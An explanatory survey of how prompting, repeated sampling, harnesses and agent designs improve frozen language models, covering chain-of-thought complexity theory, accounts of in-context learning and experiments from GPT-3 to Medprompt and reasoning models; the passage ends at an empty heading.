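# Getting more from a fixed language model without training: prompts, repeated attempts and hand-built agents

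## What can be changed around a fixed model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. A developer trains the model once, at great cost, and many people then use it without altering it. These users can still greatly affect how well it performs. They can reword a question, include a few solved examples, ask ten times and keep one answer, or write a program that gives the model files and runs the code it produces. Researchers call this work prompting, test-time computation, scaffolding or agent design. They often describe the aim as elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it has but does not show by default. Some methods are not elicitation in this sense, because they give the model things it never had.

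### Tokens, weights and context

A model handles text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. Given any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The rest of the procedure is simple, as Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, describe it: draw one token at random from that distribution, append it to the text, and repeat. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and $\theta$ for the weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training sets. The probability of a whole response is then

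$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A language model samples each token randomly, so the same input can produce a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Each token also becomes input for the tokens after it, so a model that writes out intermediate steps computes its answer from the prompt and those steps, rather than from the prompt alone.

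The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Instructions, files, earlier conversation and the model's output must all fit in it. The weights do not change during use, so nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. When a product seems to remember a user, its software has stored notes outside the model and added them to the input.

A frozen model is one whose weights $\theta$ do not change. This rules out fine-tuning, which updates some or all of the weights by training on new examples. Learned prompt vectors, which are lists of numbers tuned by an optimiser and given to the model in place of words, are also excluded. They leave $\theta$ unchanged, but finding them takes training with access to the model's internals, which most users of a commercial model lack. An automatic search over prompts in ordinary words needs no such access, so it counts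 as work on a frozen model.

### Input, calls and program

When $\theta$ is fixed, a user can still change the input $x$, how many responses $y$ the model generates, the rule for choosing among them, and the program that passes text between the model and everything else.

The input is the easiest part to change. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before it. A prompt can also include relevant documents or ask for a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer.

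Because sampling is random, repeated calls can solve a task that a single call fails. If one draw solves a given task with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent draws solves it with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, which is 89 percent for $p = 0.2$ and $k = 10$. Finding the correct draw requires a verifier, which is anything that judges whether a candidate answer is right, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model.

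The program around the model is its harness, or scaffold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a harness determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the state of the work is kept, when to check results and when to stop. The same paper treats a single question and answer as the limiting case, an agent that may call the model once and do nothing else. A workflow is a harness in which a human has fixed the order of the model calls in advance. It falls between that case and a full agent, in which the model runs in a loop, chooses the next action and sees the result.

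### One failing test, four ways to repair it

Suppose an online shop's code repository contains a failing test. The test orders six items at \$4.99 with a 10 percent discount and expects a total of \$26.95. The program returns \$26.94 because a helper function, in a file not named in the test, rounds each discounted price to the nearest cent before adding up the prices.

The developer pastes the test, the error message and the file that handles orders into a single prompt and asks for a patch. The model may well suggest rounding as the cause, but the prompt doesn't include the helper, so the model has to work around code it was not given. The patch is also untested until the developer runs it.

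The developer could instead send the same prompt ten times. The ten patches will differ, and the developer can use the test suite as a verifier by applying each patch, running the tests and keeping one that passes. This method is only as reliable as the tests. A patch that returns \$26.95 for this one order and changes nothing else would still make the failing test pass.

A workflow for the same job might locate the fault, repair it and test the result. The first model call receives the list of file names and the failing test, and returns the files most likely to contain the fault. The program pastes the contents of those files into a second call, which writes the patch, and then runs the tests. If the first call picks the wrong files, the second call receives the wrong code, and the workflow doesn't search again unless it includes a step for that.

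An agent gets the same bug report, along with tools to search, open and edit files, and run the tests. The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments, the harness runs the tool and appends the result to the context, and the model runs again. The agent might search for "round", open the helper, change it, run the tests, find that an invoice test now fails, and fix that too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) defines a step as one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow it. When the conversation outgrows the context limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which Joshi calls compaction. The agent could also hand part of the job, such as finding every caller of the helper, to a subagent, which is a separate model call or loop with its own context. The subagent would return only the list of callers.

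### What a method can supply

These set-ups help for different reasons, and it is easy to credit the wrong one. A method can supply any of four things.

| What the method supplies | Meaning | In the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an existing skill | The input steers the model towards something its weights already support | A sample patch, so that the model writes a usable patch and not an essay about rounding |
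| Missing information | Facts that neither the weights nor the earlier input contained | The text of the rounding helper |
| More computation | More tokens or more draws spent on the same information | Working through the arithmetic line by line, or nine further patches |
| Outside feedback | A reaction to the model's own attempt from something other than the model | The output of the test run |

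Information and feedback both come from outside the model, but information such as the helper's source code exists before the model writes anything, whereas feedback such as a test result depends on the patch. The difference matters most when a model reviews its own work. Huang, Block and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Sharpening Mechanism* that post-processing a model's own outputs brings in no new information, and that the extra computation uncovers an answer the model in some sense already had. This can still be very useful, since a correct patch that turns up one time in ten is of little use until something singles it out. Unlike a test run, though, a second call that rereads the patch adds no outside information, even if a diagram labels both steps "check".

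Code is a convenient source of feedback. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that code suits this role because a program can run it, inspect it and keep it as a lasting record of progress. Essays and business plans have no equivalent of a test suite, so results from programming may not carry over to them.

Most methods combine several of the four. The locate-repair-test workflow supplies information (the right files) and computation (a second call). Its test run also produces feedback, but the model never receives it if the program only uses the result to accept or reject the patch. Researchers find out how much each part contributes by running an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds one part of a system and measures the change.

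### Benchmarks and scores

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Five of them come up often.

- GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems that take a few steps each.
- GPQA asks graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search does not easily give the answer.
- SWE-bench takes real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects and runs the projects' tests on the model's patch, much as in the shop example.
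- Terminal-Bench sets jobs to be done at a computer's command line and checks the final state of the machine.
- ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so that it has to discover both the rules and the goal.

ARC-AGI-3 also shows how quickly a score can become outdated. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1 percent on games that people can solve completely. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent in a harness adapted to its provider's features.

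The usual score is pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of tasks for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. It depends on how difficulty varies between tasks as well as on the average. If a model repairs 50 of 100 bugs with probability 0.4 per attempt and never repairs the other 50, its pass@1 is 20 percent. Putting that average into the formula above would predict a pass@10 of 89 percent, but the true figure is just under 50 percent, because more attempts don't help with the bugs the model can't repair.

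Differences between methods are best given in percentage points, because ratios look most impressive when the starting score is low. A rise from 40 to 50 percent is ten points, but a 25 percent relative improvement. For example, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) is about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose first scores on the benchmark were low enough to puzzle the company.

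Cost per solved task is the total amount spent, including on failures, divided by the number of successes. If each call in the imaginary example costs five cents, one attempt per bug solves 20 bugs for \$5, or 25 cents each. Ten attempts per bug with a perfect verifier solve about 50 for \$50, or about a dollar each. Which method is better depends on how much a repaired bug is worth.

Chance also affects scores. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range computed so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, 95 percent of the ranges would contain the true value. For one run with a score near 80 percent, the interval extends about 12 percentage points either way with 40 tasks and about 3.5 with 500. Running both methods on the same tasks and comparing them task by task usually narrows the interval for the difference between them. Repeated runs also matter because the model's outputs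 are sampled randomly and can vary even on the same tasks.

### Compared with what

The gain from a method depends on the baseline it is measured against, and that baseline has changed. Early chain-of-thought prompts got models to write out steps when they tended to answer immediately. Since late 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 models, developers have trained reasoning models, which write long reasoning before answering without being asked. Much of this training is reinforcement learning that rewards outputs whose final answers are correct. Asking such a model to think step by step therefore helps less, and a gain measured on a model from 2022 is weak evidence about a current one.

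Users can often set how much a reasoning model writes, and this setting alone can change a score as much as many published methods do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort in the foundation's standard harness. The model scored 35.2 percent with reasoning off, 17.5 percent at the "low" setting and 62.7 percent at the maximum, so more effort did not help at every step. Comparisons that don't state the setting are hard to interpret.

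More effort uses more tokens, as does nearly every other method. Equal-budget comparisons account for this by allowing both methods the same number of tokens or the same amount of money. Otherwise, a new method may win only because it used more computation, which the old method could also have used.

Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, tested this on agents that operate websites. They compared three add-ons that store workflows, program functions or lessons from earlier tasks with a plain agent that could take 15 steps instead of 10. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent solved 44.8 percent of the tasks, using about 74,000 tokens per task. The best add-on solved 41.0 percent, using about 107,000. The plain agent also did better on average with the two other models tested. The add-ons therefore did not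 justify their extra tokens in these tests, although the comparison was imperfect because the plain agent's harness also removed duplicated text from the web pages, and the step limits matched the agents' budgets only roughly.

Even with matched token budgets, a comparison can be inconclusive if there are too few tasks. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) found that dividing value-added tax decisions among several agents beat a single agent with a matched token budget by 6.5 points. The extra tokens had raised the single agent's score by a point at most, which suggests that dividing the work itself helped. But with only 40 cases, the study could not rule out the budget as the explanation, and it reports the result as inconclusive.

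It is also less obvious than it sounds what "equal" should mean. Providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes, so *Escher-Loop* (2026) counts an input token as a quarter of an output token:

$$T_{\text{eq}} = T_{\text{out}} + 0.25\,T_{\text{in}}.$$

Token use is harder to compare when a model's reasoning is hidden. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that the provider's reported token counts were unreliable, so it matched the budgets it requested rather than the tokens the models used. At a requested budget of 100 thinking tokens, a sequence of agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.2 percent and a single agent scored 33.3 percent. But the sequence wrote 527 words of visible text and the single agent wrote 138, so equal budgets did not mean equal output. At a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent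 led by 55.1 percent to 50.7 percent.

Some large gains don't require extra spending. In ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, the model scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness, at a cost of \$26,098. In a second harness, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations, it scored 98.6 percent for \$17,332.

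## What theory says prompts and written steps can add

A chain of thought brings in no outside facts and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not obvious why writing one should help. Theoretical computer science explains part of the benefit in terms of how many operations a model can carry out in sequence before it must produce a token. Prompts raise the separate question of how far text placed before a question can change what a model with fixed weights computes.

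### Why writing a token adds depth

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. Each layer handles all positions in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so a model with 60 layers does about 60 steps in sequence per token, whether its input is one line or a whole book.

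Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to its next pass, so a result from the last layer can re-enter at the first. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in "effective depth" proportional to the length of the written solution. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a model's depth limits the number of serial operations it can perform when it answers immediately, and writing $T$ steps first raises that limit to $T$.

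In an earlier ablation, a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues attribute this to the dots containing no intermediate results. However, *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that a model can match any deterministic chain-of-thought computation without writing out the steps, by looping its internal vectors through the same layers in the same number of rounds.

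### Tracking five cups

Put five cups in a row, labelled A to E, and repeatedly swap the cups in two positions. What order are they in at the end? The first four swaps might go like this:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 5 | B E A D C |
| 1 and 4 | D E A B C |

A model that writes the order after every swap only has to find the last order and the next swap, then exchange two letters. Each step takes the same amount of work however long the series is, so a few layers are enough.

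A model that answers at once needs a shortcut. One exists, because two swaps in a row amount to a single reordering. The model could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, all at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but it grows, and a fixed stack of layers eventually runs out. Nobody knows a method that needs only a fixed number of rounds, and most computer scientists believe there is none. (With four cups or fewer there is one, which is why the example has five.)

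### How much each number of steps adds

Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, so it measures serial work. Four classes of problem matter here, each containing the one before it.

- $\mathsf{AC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs.
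- $\mathsf{TC}^0$ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These make it possible to count.
- $\mathsf{NC}^1$ allows only two inputs per gate but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length, as the pairing method does.
- $\mathsf{P}$ contains the problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

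In the first three, the number of gates may also grow only polynomially.

If a transformer's internal numbers have just enough digits to count positions, it can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ when it answers immediately. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the proof, which replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit and connects the circuits. Averaging over many positions is the part that needs majority gates. The five-cup problem is among the hardest in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, so if any $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits solved it for all lengths, the two classes would be the same.

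In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what written steps add to this. The table combines their results with those of Li and colleagues.

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What transformers can solve | Five cups, any number of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ | No, if $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$ |
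| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ | No, on the same condition |
| About $n$ | At least everything a finite-state machine can recognise | Yes |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$ | Yes |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Tracking five cups takes 120 states, one for each possible order. The result in the second row holds because a text of $\log n$ tokens has few enough possible versions that a wide circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

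The general result compares transformers with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. If $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ stands for the problems solvable with about $t$ written steps, and $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ for those a Turing machine solves in about $t$ operations, then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2),$$

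where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For the first inclusion, the transformer writes one token per machine operation, recording the symbol written and the direction in which the machine moved. To find out what is on the tape at the current position, it adds up the past moves, looks for the last time the machine was in the same place, and reads off what it wrote there. This construction assumes an idealised form of attention and slight changes to the standard architecture. The square on the right is there because every new token looks back at all the earlier ones.

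Feng and colleagues proved something similar for school mathematics. If $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length in one go. Yet five layers of constant width are enough to write out the working, one operation at a time. (They used remainders after division by a prime, so that each number fits in one token.)

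More recently, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, showed that small increases in the number of steps also count. For any reasonable $r(n) \geq n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathsf{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathsf{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}).$$

So transformers can solve some problems with about $n^{1.01}$ steps that they cannot solve with about $n$. The proof does not give a practical example.

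### Conjectures, long inputs and training

Some of these results depend on unproved conjectures. No one has shown that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ differs from $\mathsf{NC}^1$, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that no one has ruled out that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ equals $\mathsf{P}$. The hierarchy theorem needs no conjecture because it rests on a 1965 theorem about Turing machines. The cup result doesn't need one either if the model's numbers have a fixed number of digits, as they do in practice. Li and colleagues showed that such a model, answering without written steps, can solve only problems in $\mathsf{AC}^0$, and the cup problem is provably outside that class.

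A more serious practical problem is that the theorems are asymptotic. They show that for any given depth, some input is too long, but not that such an input would fit in a context window. Suppose each round of the pairing method took three layers. A 60-layer model could then do 20 rounds, enough for a million swaps. If such a model fails on 1,000 swaps when it answers immediately, that is probably because it didn't learn the shortcut during training.

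The theorems do not cover training. Proofs that a transformer can express a solution usually rely on weights chosen by hand, and gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error) may not find similar ones. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch on a version of the cup problem with arbitrary reorderings of five items. Some learned to give only the answer, and others to write each intermediate order first. A third group had the intermediate orders as training targets but could not feed them back into the input. This group tested whether written steps help only because they give the model more to learn from. Only the models that wrote and reread the steps solved the task well. Accuracy without written steps was mostly about 20 percent, the same as guessing among five. On addition modulo 7, which does not need serial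 work, shallow models in the third group could handle sequences of reasonable length.

Feng and colleagues likewise found that direct answers mostly scored below 60 percent on their tasks, while models trained on enough worked solutions learned to write correct ones, even for inputs longer than those in training. In both sets of experiments, the models were given the correct steps during training. When training rewards only the final answer, the model has to find the steps itself, and *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) argues that this works only with the right data. The proofs assume that every step is correct, but a real model's errors can compound over many steps.

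### Two accounts of learning from examples

Few-shot prompts need a different explanation, since their examples are in place before the model writes anything. One account treats them as evidence about which familiar task the user has in mind. Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, give the example of the sentence "I didn't enjoy the movie". In the training data, such a sentence might come before more criticism, a sentiment label or a French translation. Examples narrow this down. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that models do this by implicit Bayesian inference. If $E$ is the set of examples, $x$ the new input and $\tau$ a possible task, the prediction is

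$$p(y \mid x, E) = \sum_{\tau} p(y \mid x, \tau)\, p(\tau \mid x, E).$$

Suppose a model starts with a 1 percent probability that the task is to label a review and a 99 percent probability that it is to continue the review. Suppose also that each labelled example is 50 times as likely if the task is labelling. One example raises the probability of labelling to 34 percent, and two raise it to 96 percent. This would explain why a handful of examples can be enough. But examples cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) develops this view and concludes that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights.

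On the other account, the weights contain a learning algorithm, and the examples are its data. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers can fit a linear model to the examples in a prompt by imitating gradient descent. The simplest case predicts $y$ as $wx$. Starting from $w = 0$, one step of size $\eta$ on the squared error gives the prediction

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x).$$

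This is a sum of the example answers $y_i$, each weighted by how well its input $x_i$ matches the new input $x$. Attention without its usual normalisation computes sums of this form. With the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 6)$, a new input of 2 and $\eta = 0.1$, the result is $0.1 \times (4 + 36) = 4$, which is right for $y = 2x$. The model doesn't need to store the value $w = 2$ in its weights.

The two accounts are compatible, because a model may infer that the task is to fit a line and then run an algorithm that fits it. Petrov and colleagues count such an algorithm as one more skill from pretraining, and a very useful one, because it applies to functions that were not in the training data. But both accounts come from simplified settings, and neither establishes what a large commercial model does with a particular prompt.

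### What a prefix cannot change

Petrov and colleagues also looked at what happens inside attention when something is placed in front of the content. They studied prefixes made of freely chosen vectors at every layer, which can do anything that a text prompt can do and more. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score for how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$. The attention weight is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}.$$

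Fine-tuning can change the attention scores between content positions, but a prefix leaves them unchanged and adds a term to the softmax denominator. If the prefix receives a share $a_i$ of the attention, every other weight shrinks by the same factor, to $A_{ij}(1 - a_i)$. For example, if the prefix takes half the attention, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and their ratios don't change. The layer's output at that position moves from $t_i$ to $a_i v + (1 - a_i)\,t_i$, where, for a prefix of length one, the vector $v$ depends only on the prefix.

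In a small experiment, a one-layer transformer learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91 percent accuracy. Fine-tuning all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85 percent accuracy, while training a prefix instead gave 0. A second model had learned four tasks, with nothing in the input to indicate which one to do. It did each about a quarter of the time, and a prefix raised that to between 90 and 98 percent for the chosen task. A prefix also let a deeper model that had learned to sort and to add one do both together with 93 percent accuracy, but prefix training reached only 1 percent on counting how often each digit occurs.

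The exact result holds within a single layer. A prefix changes what the first layer passes on, so it can alter attention in the second, though in a more restricted way than fine-tuning. It can also lead the model to write different tokens, which later positions attend to. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes significantly changed attention patterns in large language models but still performed badly, and concluded that fixed attention is probably not why they do. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their limits apply to large models, which have many more skills to select and combine.

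### One transformer that can run any program

A theorem by Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, seems to suggest the opposite. They proved that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt and enough written steps. Their prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes. Its instructions move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or halt. The transformer executes the program and records its progress in its chain of thought. The prompt is finite but works for infinitely many inputs, so it can't list all the answers.

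The two results differ in how the weights were set. Qiu and colleagues chose weights that make the transformer act as an interpreter for programs. Petrov and colleagues trained their model to sort lists in ascending order, and no prefix they trained made it sort in descending order. The existence of one transformer that can run any program does not imply that a given transformer can. In the extreme case, a transformer whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every prompt. A commercial model lies somewhere in between. It can follow many written procedures, so it has some of the interpreter's abilities, but how many is an empirical question. Real models also have finite context windows, while Turing completeness requires room for any number of steps.

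Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved limits specifically for text prompts. A prompt much shorter than a long answer barely changes the average probability the model gives to each of the answer's tokens. It could still change a few decisive tokens, since these have little effect on the average. If the prompt is far too long, it takes almost all the attention, and the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. The length at which this happens depends on the model, so a user can't tell from the theorem whether 100,000 tokens is too many.

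They also proved that finding the best prompt of limited length is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Finally, they bounded the number of examples needed to trust a prompt's measured success rate. If the prompt may be any string of up to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, their bound requires about 890,000 examples to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that the measured rate is within ten points of the true one. For a user comparing 100 prompts written in advance, a standard statistical bound requires only about 415.

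## Experiments on examples and step-by-step prompts

Until about 2020, the usual way to get a language model to do a new task was to fine-tune it on thousands of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a few examples in the prompt could replace fine-tuning. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on more than two dozen datasets without changing those weights. It compared three conditions: an instruction only, one solved example, and as many examples as would fit in the model's context window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100.

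How much the examples helped depended on the task. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | No example | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Word analogies from a US college entrance test | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Removing random symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
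| Restoring a word written backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Examples helped little on trivia questions, since they could not supply a fact missing from the weights. The word puzzles are artificial tasks that rarely occur in ordinary text, and GPT-3 could hardly do them from an instruction alone. Brown and colleagues took the improvement with examples as a sign that the model learned these tasks from the prompt. But a single example raised accuracy on symbol removal from 8 to 45 percent, so part of the gain may have come from clarifying the task. Even 100 examples did not help with words written backwards.

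Arithmetic showed another limit. With examples that gave only the answers, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80 percent of three-digit additions and about 10 percent of five-digit ones. It often failed to carry a one. Longer sums need more successive steps, and a model that answers immediately can't write them down.

### Worked solutions in the prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the few-shot format and added the intermediate steps to each example. In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must work out how many it has now. The model answered 27 when the prompt included a similar problem about tennis balls with only its answer, 11. When the tennis-ball example also showed that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model wrote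 that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

The full prompt had eight such examples, which the researchers wrote by hand. On GSM8K, it raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model, which has 540 billion weights, from 17.9 to 56.9 percent. The score of a version of GPT-3 rose from 15.6 to 46.9 percent. The gains were largest on problems with several steps. PaLM scored 94.1 percent on one-step problems with either prompt, but its score on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, rose from 42.2 to 94.7 percent.

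Small models did not benefit from step-by-step prompts. The accuracy of PaLM with 8 billion weights fell from 4.9 to 4.1 percent on GSM8K, and other small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. The theory assumes that every step is correct, so these results do not contradict it.

Two ablations rule out simpler explanations for why reasoning in the examples helps. When the examples gave the answer first and the reasoning second, the model did about as well as with no reasoning at all, so the reasoning does more than bring relevant knowledge to the surface. Examples with just an equation before the answer helped with one- and two-step problems, but not much on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is the hard part. Most of the remaining errors were not arithmetic mistakes, since passing PaLM's equations to a calculator raised its score by less than two points.

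### "Let's think step by step"

Later that year, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were largely unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. In a second call, they gave the model that reasoning, followed by a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the number from its reply. They tested all four kinds of prompt on the same version of GPT-3.

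| Prompt | What the model gets along with the apple problem | Score on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A cue for the answer | 10.4 |
| Few-shot | Eight other problems with their answers | 15.6 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" | 40.7 |
| Few-shot chain of thought | Eight other problems with full working | 48.7 |

The five-word prompt therefore gave about four fifths of the gain from eight worked solutions. Those words contain no information about arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to solve many of these problems. This is one of the clearest cases of elicitation. The prompt also helped on a problem much like the five cups of the previous section, raising accuracy from 31.3 to 52.4 percent with three shuffled objects to track. It did not help on commonsense questions, and the score on one set of them fell from 68.8 to 64.6. The model sometimes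 reasoned sensibly on these questions and then named several options when only one could be right.

### Examples with random answers

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models learn a task from the solved examples in a prompt. If they do, wrong solutions should lower accuracy a lot. The experiments covered 26 datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or choosing one of several answers. Each prompt contained 16 examples, whose correct labels were replaced with random ones. Accuracy dropped by only 0 to 5 points and usually stayed well above the score without examples.

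Random labels are sometimes right by chance, so the researchers also tried examples in which every label was wrong. In three of four set-ups, the model still kept more than 90 percent of the gain from examples. Other changes did more harm. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

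This fits the Bayesian account of few-shot prompting, in which examples help a model identify a task it has already learned. But the tasks were all classification or multiple choice, where a model may already be able to do the task and need examples only for the format. In GPT-3's word puzzles, the examples also had to show the rule. The content of the examples mattered in arithmetic as well. When Kojima and colleagues prompted their model with worked examples of commonsense questions, it scored 27.0 percent on MultiArith problems, compared with 88.2 percent with worked arithmetic examples.

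### Medprompt

By 2023, researchers were combining these methods into longer procedures. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) introduced Medprompt, a method for answering medical exam questions with GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model. For each new question, a program finds the most similar questions in a solved set and adds them to the prompt, along with step-by-step solutions that GPT-4 wrote itself. The program then asks GPT-4 the new question several times, changing the order of the answer options each time, and chooses the final answer by majority vote.

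With Medprompt, GPT-4 became the first system to score above 90 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It made 27 percent fewer errors than the best specialist method, a lead of three to four percentage points. The result showed that prompting could beat models with special medical training, though prompting may not account for the whole lead, because GPT-4 was also a different model from its competitors.

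The Medprompt ablation is better evidence on that. According to *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), the developers added Medprompt's parts one at a time and found that each significantly improved GPT-4's score. Each gain was measured on top of the parts already added, so the gains could have been different in another order. In that paper, the same group also tried Medprompt on the reasoning model o1-preview, and parts of it did not help.

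### Step-by-step prompts on newer models

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague and colleagues (2024) combined published results and concluded that chain of thought helps mainly on mathematical and symbolic tasks, as theory would predict. But the original experiments used different models, prompts and ways of extracting the answer, and a meta-analysis of this kind inherits all those differences, as Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) point out in *ReasonLab*.

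*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton business school, 2025) tested eight models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times per prompt. For the five that were not reasoning models, adding "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by between 4.4 points (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash), compared with asking for the answer alone. Their answers also took 35 to 600 percent longer.

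Written reasoning can help a model with hard questions and still introduce occasional errors on easy ones, a drawback that one trial per question would have hidden. With written reasoning, the share of questions that a model got right all 25 times rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell by 17.2 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Small changes in reliability have a large effect on this measure. A model that answers a question correctly with probability 0.99 has a 78 percent chance of 25 correct answers in a row, but at 0.95 the chance is only 28 percent.

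Step-by-step prompts hardly changed the scores of the three reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained about three points on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about three, while each took 20 to 80 percent longer to answer. Meincke and colleagues judged that the gains rarely justify the extra time.

### What counts as answering directly

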